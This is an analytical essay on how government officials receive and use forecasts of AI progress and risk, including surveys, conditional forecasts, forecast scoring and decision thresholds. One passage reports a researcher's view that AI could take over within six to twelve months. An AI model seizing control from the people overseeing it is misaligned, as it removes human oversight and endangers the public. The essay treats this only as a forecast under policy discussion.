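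Officials predicted how AI would affect various aspects of life between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a weaker American democracy, while 62% expected more innovation. 48% thought AI would reduce the number of local jobs, and 17% thought it would increase it. 38% expected AI to make the national economy grow, 24% expected it to make the economy shrink and 22% didn't know.

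ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and some of the answers changed a lot:

| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans only) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats only) | 75% | 84% |

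Answers about specific effects were more stable. In their main analysis, which treats "don't know" as a neutral answer, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of them. When they instead estimated what people who answered "don't know" would otherwise have said, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. The apparent stability therefore depends partly on how the researchers treated "don't know" answers. Many of these officials were uncertain, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

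Different people answered each wave of the survey, so the results can't show that any one official changed their mind. But the samples were random and the overall shift was large, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

AI researchers changed their views over nearly the same period. ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and October 2023. Both groups may have changed their views because they had seen ChatGPT. That is a simpler explanation than the researchers' forecasts influencing the politicians, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes.

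Neither American survey is a good guide to what members of the UK or European parliaments expect. IST surveyed only people based in the United States, and Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other countries, or even to state and federal politicians. They recommend comparisons with places that regulate AI differently, such as the EU.

### Why agreement wouldn't prove influence

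Officials could give the same date for AGI as forecasters without having got it from a forecast. IST's respondents were following AI during an eventful spring, and several said their timelines had shortened in recent months. Most of them use AI tools at least several times a week. An official who saw an AI model struggle with a short memo one year and write working software the next could easily conclude that AGI was near without reading a survey.

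The way IST recruited respondents could also produce agreement. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose a career in AI policy, join the networks IST recruited from, and spend 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it. Some may have chosen that career years ago because of a forecast, but that influence wouldn't be detectable in a survey taken now. IST could have learned more by asking respondents which forecasts they had seen.

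Ordinary Americans have given even earlier dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median US adult, excluding those who answered "never", expected AGI within two years and human-level AI within five. Very few respondents can have got these dates from research on AI timelines.

Their answers are also hard to take literally, since the two terms mean much the same thing to most specialists. In the main survey that year, 20% of people said that AI was already sentient. Yet LEAP found that the public expects much slower progress than experts do when both groups forecast specific developments. An early date for "AGI" may therefore show little more than that the person finds today's AI impressive. Officials know more about AI than the average adult, but IST also asked them to predict when something broadly labeled "AGI" would arrive,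 without giving a test for whether it had.

Officials' views on risk suggest that they form their own opinions about AI rather than copying someone else's, though the evidence is weak because the questions differ. Epoch AI describes a self-selected group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. IST's respondents gave fairly similar dates, but only a quarter of them gave even a 10% chance to a much smaller catastrophe. If they took their dates from people worried about AI safety, they didn't also adopt those people's views on risk.

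### Colleagues who "think they have time"

IST asked respondents what the biggest gap was in the national security community's understanding of AI. The most common answer was that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that colleagues "think they have time to act, react, and plan". Some said colleagues were only now starting conversations that specialists had been having for years.

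IST reports "near-universal agreement" that the sector underestimates the pace of progress. The question encouraged this answer because it assumed that there was a gap, and because it was optional, so people who thought the community understood AI well had little reason to respond. One dissenting respondent said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Both views could be right, since an official can trust today's AI too much and still be unprepared for the next model.

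If the majority is right that its colleagues underestimate the pace of AI, the wider national security community would presumably give a date later than 2032. To check this, a survey would need to put IST's question to a random sample of officials, the kind of sample CivicPulse used for local politicians.

Several respondents objected to the question itself. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," wrote one, using IST's abbreviation "ASI" for superintelligence. Another argued that the government can improve its capabilities with AI without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. Others suspected AI companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment.

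The objection that AGI forecasts don't help officials is reasonable for many decisions. An agency that wants software to translate intercepted messages needs to know whether the software works, and a date for AGI won't help with that. The objection is weaker for a law that has to last ten years, because its drafters must assume something about what AI will do in that time. They could avoid mentioning AGI by using, for example, forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI will be able to complete by the law's review date.

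The survey's main result, a median of 2032, may also leave out these sceptics. Respondents could skip the question about dates, and anyone who thought AGI was a meaningless term had good reason to.

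## Why officials make little use of the forecasts they receive

In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that decision makers have "historically underused forecasts". They blame this partly on what forecasts leave out. An official told that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether any particular action would change that chance.

This diagnosis is plausible, but Sarma's team cite no study for it, and their later chapters add no evidence that officials underuse forecasts. Their way of writing the review may have made this gap easier to miss. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher wrote outlines, and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turned them into drafts. The researchers found wrong dates, misattributed quotations, references to papers that didn't exist, and claims without adequate support in the drafts. All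 four then checked every reference, partly with language models. This should have removed the false references, but it wouldn't flag a claim that had no reference.

They also collected no data of their own and say that their review isn't systematic. Their claim about underuse is best read as the experience of people who work in policy research. The claim is consistent with what happened to the American intelligence agencies' prediction market, which few reports cited, but that case doesn't show that a missing link to decisions caused the underuse.

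Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. Three are about using forecasts: building scenarios from them, deciding in advance which developments should prompt a rethink, and asking how the forecast would change under different policies. The other five would improve the forecasts themselves, through a wider range of methods, independent tests of influential models, continuous evaluation of AI's abilities, faster monitoring, and better records at AI companies of how much AI research is automated. Better forecasts won't help much if officials ignore them for other reasons. The team answers that decision makers can use better indicators to judge when to revisit a plan, but this assumes they intend to revisit it.

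### What a conditional forecast adds

Suppose the science ministry fears that criminals will use AI to shut down much of the country's hospital network before its law comes up for review in 2034. Forecasters put the risk at 20%. The ministry can afford to make AI companies either report security incidents or pass security tests before releasing a model, but not both. It asks the forecasters again, and they put the risk at 18% with reporting and 8% with testing.

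From the 20% alone, the ministry can see that it has a problem but not which policy to prefer. According to the second answer, testing would lower the risk by ten percentage points more than reporting, so staff can now compare the policies by debating costs, which they know how to do. Suppose an attack would cost the country £5 billion, reporting would cost £20 million and testing would cost £300 million. Testing would then save an extra £500 million on average for an extra £280 million, so the ministry should choose it. If an attack would cost only £2 billion, the extra saving would be £200 million, and the ministry should choose reporting.

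A hurried official might compare the 18% with the original 20% and conclude that reporting achieves almost nothing. But the 20% already allows for the chance that the ministry will act. These figures would be consistent with it:

| What the ministry does | How likely forecasters think this is | Risk of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 22% |
| Reporting | 15% | 18% |
| Testing | 10% | 8% |
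| Overall | 100% | 20% |

Multiplying each risk by the likelihood of that choice gives 16.5%, 2.7% and 0.8%, which add up to 20%. The risk is 22% if the ministry does nothing and 18% with reporting, so reporting lowers it by four points, not the two points found by comparing 18% with the overall 20%. The ministry should always ask what the risk would be if it did nothing.

The ministry also has to word the question carefully. If it asks only "What is the risk if we require testing?", forecasters may assume that a government would require testing only after a narrow escape, when the danger was already high. They could then give a high figure even if they thought testing worked well. The ministry should tell them to assume that it makes the choice today, with no new information about the danger.

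Existing AI surveys seldom include questions about how a government's choices would change outcomes. LEAP's ninth wave included questions about catastrophe under rapid and slow AI progress, but no ministry can choose the pace of progress. Karger's team came closer when they asked respondents how six policies would affect growth and employment.

### Why such forecasts are hard to score

If the ministry requires testing, nobody will find out what would have happened with reporting. Nobody can score the forecasts of 18% and 22%, although the ministry relied on both when it compared its options.

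Even the 8% forecast is hard to check, because the ministry is passing only one law and will see only one outcome. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If no attack happens, the outcome counts as 0. Somebody who said 8% then scores 0.0064, and somebody who said 18% scores 0.0324. Somebody who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0, even if the country was just lucky. With 50 similar cases, officials could start to tell a true risk of 8% from one of 18%, because the first would produce about four attacks and the second about nine.

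Conditional forecasts also give people with an agenda more room to exaggerate. A forecaster who favours testing could claim that the risk would be 40% if the ministry required reporting instead. If this persuades the ministry to require testing, nobody can score the 40% forecast because its condition was never met, so the exaggeration doesn't hurt the forecaster's record.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show sooner who is accurate. The ministry could do something similar if the companies could apply different rules in different hospital regions. It could try each policy in a few randomly chosen regions, ask forecasters how many break-ins every region would report within a year, and then score both sets of answers. That would test the forecasters' judgement about ordinary break-ins, though they could still be wrong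 about a rare national attack.

### Definitions that change the advice

A conditional forecast doesn't help if officials disagree about what counts as the event it depends on. In RAND crisis exercises, this disagreement affected what participants wanted the president to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same scenario, each led by somebody playing the National Security Advisor. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support.

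Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

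In these discussions, agreeing on a date wouldn't have been enough to agree on a policy. Two advisers could both accept "AGI in 12 months" and recommend opposite policies because one imagines a decisive weapon and the other imagines AI that does office work very well. The crisis was invented, so the discussions don't show how often real officials set a forecast aside because of its definition.

Sarma and colleagues suggest separating three events that people often treat as one: an AI system with a given ability first exists, organisations adopt it widely, and it starts to change the economy or national security on a large scale. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They advise security agencies to watch for the first event, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anybody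 sells it. Labour ministries can wait for measurable effects on jobs before adjusting benefits, provided they have already set up the systems to do so.

This makes it easier to send a forecast to the right department, but it requires survey teams to ask about all three events. ESPAI's main questions cover only the first.

### Officials and uncertain numbers

Interviews by Samotin's and Ciocca's teams gave mixed evidence on whether officials resist numerical probabilities. An experiment, unlike interviews, can settle what people do with a probability once they have it.

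Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or people who run aid programmes. Participants divided 100% probability among the possible effects of a programme meant to raise school enrolment. They did this again after seeing two invented study results.

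Vivalt and Coville randomly made the results better or worse than each person expected. They also showed some people a narrow confidence interval, some a wide one and some none. A confidence interval is the range of effects that fits a study's data reasonably well, so a careful reader should change their mind less when it is wide.

People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the range. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of this on someone who reads six typical studies. That person would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reader would expect 4.1. They would also be too confident, giving a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

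Policymakers started out more certain than researchers, though they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in either bias, so the experiment is no evidence that officials handle numbers worse than the researchers who supply them. The finding about confidence intervals is less certain than the one about good news, since it was statistically significant in only one of three main tests.

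In another part of the experiment, participants saw results from real studies and divided a small fund between two programmes and further research. They knew that the organisers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When one programme's results had wide ranges, participants gave it 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more. They may therefore notice uncertainty more when they have a decision to make, which would support the advice to tie forecasts to choices.

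These results apply only partly to AI timelines. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. With a timeline survey, showing the sample size could mislead officials who have learned to trust large studies. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents make it a precise measure of what researchers think on average, but even 20,000 respondents wouldn't bring anyone much closer to knowing when HLMI will arrive.

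Officials may also disagree about what counts as good news. An early date for AGI may please a trade minister and alarm a defence minister. *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* reports that, when given new forecasts of global warming, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change reacted far more to unexpectedly bad news than to good. If officials treat AI forecasts the same way, those who are already worried will respond most to early dates, and publishing more forecasts could increase disagreement among colleagues.

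### Forecasts that arrive late

Forecasts can also be out of date by the time they reach officials. Sarma's team had this problem with their own review. Four companies released leading models within 25 days while the team was writing, and two of them released newer ones within minutes of each other during peer review. A table in the finished review rates the best models "well below expert level" on the FrontierMath problems, but by July 2026 the United Nations panel was reporting a score of 88%.

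The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. The 2025 edition came out in January and had to be updated in October and November because AI was improving too fast for an annual report.

Published forecasts take more time to reach officials. IST closed its survey of national security specialists on 15 July 2026 and published the results in September. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a meeting with people from government and industry to discuss the results. IST announced the meeting in late October, when the answers were at least three months old.

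Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that works more like quantitative finance, with many indicators that analysts update as evidence comes in. This would suit a security agency that can act within days, but a legislature can't amend a law every month. Drafters who receive a new date with each update may reasonably wait until the dates stop changing.

The team also write that it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That is a sensible warning against reacting to small forecast revisions, but how much the difference matters depends on the decision. If the science ministry's 2024 law had a four-year review, the first review would fall in 2028, and AGI would arrive before it only on the earlier date.

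### When informing politicians did change policy

Politicians sometimes act on research that somebody brings to them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a confederation of Brazilian local governments. In the larger one, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, showed the mayors an example letter, and gave them a printed summary. About 38% of those invited came.

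Interviewers phoned mayors and tax officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by about ten percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited to a session on tax with all those they hadn't, because mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on tax collection to begin with. The difference was roughly four points across all the invited mayors, which works out at ten points for the 38% who attended. However, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 20 points.

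In the smaller experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores. They then saw the result of a real study and estimated again. On average, their estimates moved about a third of the way towards the study's figure, although around a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result.

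Hjort and colleagues found no sign that these officials responded more to good news or to results that confirmed their views. This conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's findings, so officials may not all be biased towards good news. But both teams found that officials paid too little attention to precision. One of the childhood studies was about eleven times the size of another, but the Brazilian officials gave it less than twice the relative weight.

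The tax experiment is good evidence that officials aren't indifferent to research in general, but reminder letters were close to an ideal case. They were cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor had the power to introduce them. Several trials had also measured their effect, whereas nobody can run a trial on the arrival of AGI. A mayor could check the next year's tax receipts to see whether the advice had worked, while an official who acts on a forecast date of 2047 will probably retire before the outcome is known.

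The session also gave mayors a recommendation, which a timeline survey doesn't. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well. If so, an official who receives a think tank's briefing on AI may respond mainly to its proposal, and the forecast in it may make little difference.

### Elections and departing staff

A politician has less reason to prepare for an event that will probably happen under a successor. Sarma and colleagues note that stronger unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government would have to start before AI had displaced many workers. Voters would see the cost of these programmes before the benefits.

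A common argument is that politicians have more reason to prepare too much than too little, because a failure to prepare would be obvious and easy to blame on somebody, while the costs of preparing too much are spread out and hard to see. But this gives politicians a reason to act early only if they expect to be in office when things go wrong. IST's respondents gave a median date of 2032 for AGI. A minister who took office in 2026 for four years would have left by then, and by ESPAI's date of 2047, several successors would have left too.

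About 16% of the mayors in the Brazilian experiment were starting a final term and couldn't stand again, which allows a small test of whether politicians lose interest in evidence near the end of their time in office. These mayors were no less likely to attend the session, and they weren't clearly less likely to adopt the letters. But there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference. The letters could also bring in money within the same term, so the result is weak evidence about policies whose benefits come after a politician has left.

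Staff who understand a forecast may also leave before anybody needs it. Horizon, for example, funds its fellows for one or two years. A fellow could explain to a congressional office why ESPAI's two dates are 69 years apart, then leave before the office drafts a bill. Most fellows stay in policy work, but not necessarily in the same office.

In Brazil, the information spread beyond the mayors who attended the session. Their tax officials gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect one to two years later, with the average error falling from about 7 percentage points to about 5.5. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the printed summary helped, since mayors could pass it on. An office that uses an AI forecast could similarly file the survey's definition and date of collection with the draft law, so that the next adviser has more than just the forecast year.

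### Nobody has to reply

AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers designed to last for years. Sarma and colleagues observe that government policy didn't change dramatically in response to any one of these milestones. They think officials find it hard to agree in advance which milestones matter, or what to do when AI reaches them.

For this reason the team advises against tripwires that set off a policy automatically, but wants explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Somebody has to carry out these reassessments. The team writes that forecasts rarely enter planning without coordination by senior officials, but doesn't say which office should provide it.

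The 2016 White House report recommended that a subcommittee track AI milestones and report to senior officials, but the recommendation would not have required those officials to act on the reports.

Predd and colleagues designed their exercises so that participants heard the news from the person playing the National Security Advisor and had to send the president a recommendation. Someone who emails a forecast to a real ministry can't count on a meeting or a reply. Even in the exercises, participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether building AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

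A legislature could require officials to consider new evidence without deciding the policy in advance. For example, the science ministry's law could give the minister 60 days after an independent evaluator finds that AI can complete month-long software projects to write to parliament, stating whether the review should come sooner and why. The minister could still answer that nothing needs to change, but would have to read the evidence first, and the letter would publicly record how the ministry had used it.

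## Whether the forecasts are reliable enough to act on

If forecasts about AI are little better than guesses, officials may be right to ignore them. Researchers have compared many short-term forecasts of AI's test results and revenue with what happened. They cannot yet do this for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they could never confirm a forecast of human extinction because no one would survive to do so.

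### The case against extinction probabilities

The best-known case against using extinction forecasts in government is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a state owes people a good reason for limiting their freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. A probability, they say, isn't a good reason unless the forecaster can justify it.

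Past cases can justify a probability. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

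A reliable theory can also justify a probability, even for an event nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate the frequency of much larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk has no equivalent theory because it depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

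Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only point to their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at judging very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster hugely exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. The Brier score would need around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the other forecaster is better.

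That number is so large partly because it is for two people answering different questions, so luck largely hides the difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, tens of thousands would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question was about an event with a true chance below 1%. This still doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody has a thousand comparable disasters to score, and someone who judges the risk of rare floods well may judge the risk from AI badly.

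Forecasts of extinction risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the middle half of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%.

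Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' estimates, which would rule out ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10%. But they accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects if the question is meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

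### Replies, and the critics' later position

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the AI risk podcast Doom Debates accused the two critics of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. This mostly misses their objection, which is that these particular probabilities have too little evidence behind them. They accept that one can give a probability to a unique event.

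Aryeh Englander made a better reply in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that uncertainty weakens the case against acting as well as the case for it. The critics say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast with no reference class. Englander agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, and added that they should also do good if it is high.

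Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. It is also a much stronger argument against banning AI development than against requiring companies to report accidents.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the guesswork either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. The critics take this as a sign that officials can't interpret such numbers, but without the number, nobody would have known that her optimism allowed for a 15% chance of catastrophe.

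The two critics repeated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They added that the effects of policies are also uncertain, so a government may not know whether a restriction would do good or harm. For instance, limiting powerful AI to a few companies could leave many products with the same weakness.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended this general view "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He said people should take that possibility seriously. An official who follows his advice still needs at least a rough idea of how likely such a break is.

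### Scores so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to score its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers 38 of the 172 questions.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than most participants had expected. Participants were even further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On average across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

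A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens may just have been unlucky. Four such results in the same direction look more like a bias, though they aren't four separate mistakes, because all four resulted from better language models.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Officials therefore can't assume that forecasters always underestimate technological progress.

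Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the trend formula. Many questions were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured the formulas.

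Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the 18 months up to October 2026. Experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. He says it would have worked well to expect events in six to 18 months when company leaders predicted them within six. Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, also scored his own forecasts. By his count, three were within the ranges he had given and two were much too low.

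Epoch AI scored predictions for the end of 2025 from the 421 self-selected forecasters described earlier. The table combines the two sets of results:

| Question | Who answered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on a test of fixing software faults, end of 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | Same | 62% | 82% |
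| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Same | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Best score on a hard programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most LEAP panellists | 3 hours | Reached in spring 2026 |
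| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI first solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking because the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Todd also did badly on this question, giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

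But a comparison made in October 2026 makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. A forecast for the end of 2026 proves too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Epoch AI's questions avoid this problem because the year they covered had ended, and their results are more mixed. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or overall economic growth by now.

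Even very good forecasters have found it hard to keep up with AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who ranked third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. The best model in January managed tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model managed about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. But the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is becoming harder to tell whether such forecasts are right.

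Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on timing and definitions. In March 2025 Anthropic's leader, Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this probably wasn't true even at Anthropic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, also marks the prediction false, and objects that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction by a blogger who had expected to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei hadn't been far wrong, which fits Todd's rule about adding up to a year.

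### From next year's test scores to distant dates

A ministry cannot yet use forecasters' short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's results, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

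This is unsurprising because the two kinds of forecast depend on different beliefs. Two people can agree that AI will score 40% on a mathematics test next year and still disagree about HLMI by decades. Next year's score won't settle their disagreement if one thinks such tests measure progress towards HLMI and the other thinks AI could get full marks and still be unable to run a company.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives evidence that tests can be a poor guide to ordinary work. He compared new figures from inside OpenAI and Google with projections of how long a task AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original "AI 2027" projection was more than 100 times too long for both companies. These projections of real research work were far too high, although forecasts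 of test scores were often too low. But revenue also grew faster than expected, so customers evidently find AI useful even if it can't finish very long projects alone.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. They also point out that AI researchers know the field but may not be skilled forecasters, that superforecasters may have the skill without the knowledge, and that nobody knows which group deserves more weight.

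The recent errors are still some evidence about later dates. A superforecaster who chose 2047 partly because they expected AI to fail at difficult mathematics until the 2030s should now choose an earlier year, but one who chose it because companies are slow to reorganise has much less reason to change.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AI forecast can affect when AI arrives, unlike a forecast of an asteroid's path, which can't move the asteroid. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip companies then started to plan around it, because any company that fell behind expected to lose customers.

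A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could speed up its arrival by attracting investors and talented researchers, or by starting a race. Suppose AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2035, but a forecast of 2030 persuades two governments to spend heavily to avoid coming second, and it arrives in 2030. The forecaster will look very accurate, although the date would have been wrong if nobody had believed it.

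Other forecasters hope to be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants to pause development until AI is much safer. If companies pause and no takeover happens, critics will be able to call his forecast a false alarm, even if the pause prevented the takeover.

Sometimes any number a forecaster publishes will be wrong, because the government's response to it changes the risk. Suppose the risk of a major AI attack is 30% if the science ministry does nothing and 5% if it acts. If the forecaster publishes 20% or more, the ministry will act and the risk will fall to 5%. If the forecaster publishes a lower number, the ministry will do nothing and the risk will stay at 30%.

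The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two conditional forecasts, but only one of them can be scored. Scores are therefore least informative about the forecasts that influenced people most. This probably matters little for the results in the table, since few officials acted on LEAP's predictions of test scores. It matters more for predictions by company chiefs, who can direct money and staff towards making them come true.

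### When the exact probability matters

Officials sometimes need to know only whether a probability is above a threshold, not its precise value. Suppose the science ministry could spend £200 million on a precaution that would certainly prevent an AI disaster costing £10 billion. The precaution is worth taking if it saves more than it costs on average. It does if the probability of the disaster without it is above 2%, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

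If one forecaster says 5% and another says 60%, they disagree enormously about AI, but both figures are above 2% and support the precaution. The ministry needn't work out who is right. If the precaution costs £3 billion instead, C/L rises to 30% and the disagreement becomes decisive:

| Forecast | Average loss prevented | At a cost of £200 million (threshold 2%) | At a cost of £3 billion (threshold 30%) |
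|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £500 million | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 20% | £2 billion | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 60% | £6 billion | Worth taking | Worth taking |

The ministry should therefore calculate the threshold before it consults forecasters. It can then ask them whether the risk is above 30%, which is easier to answer than exactly how high it is. If every credible forecast is on the same side of the threshold, more forecasting won't change the decision.

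The calculation assumes, among other things, that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent the disaster only one time in ten, the average saving falls by nine-tenths and the threshold rises from 2% to 20%, so a forecast of 5% no longer supports taking the precaution. If the precaution might make a disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions would, a higher probability of disaster could be a reason against it.

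The ministry also has to know what would happen if it did nothing. A reader of the critics' 2024 essay pointed out that this is unusually hard to predict for AI. Companies have little reason to reduce their emissions without a climate policy, but AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that. Forecasters may make very different assumptions about how much of this work companies would do without a policy.

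The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing £10 billion as equal to a certain loss of £100 million. A government might reasonably pay extra to avoid the larger loss, which would lower the threshold. The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, and harms that are hard to express in pounds, such as a loss of freedom.

The rule is hardest to apply to human extinction. If the loss is valued at £1,000 trillion, a precaution costing £10 billion has a threshold of 0.001%, and the ministry would have to know whether the true risk was above or below one in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can test this kind of judgement. A higher value for human survival would push the threshold even closer to zero and justify almost any precaution. The rule is much more useful for losses of a size that governments already deal with.

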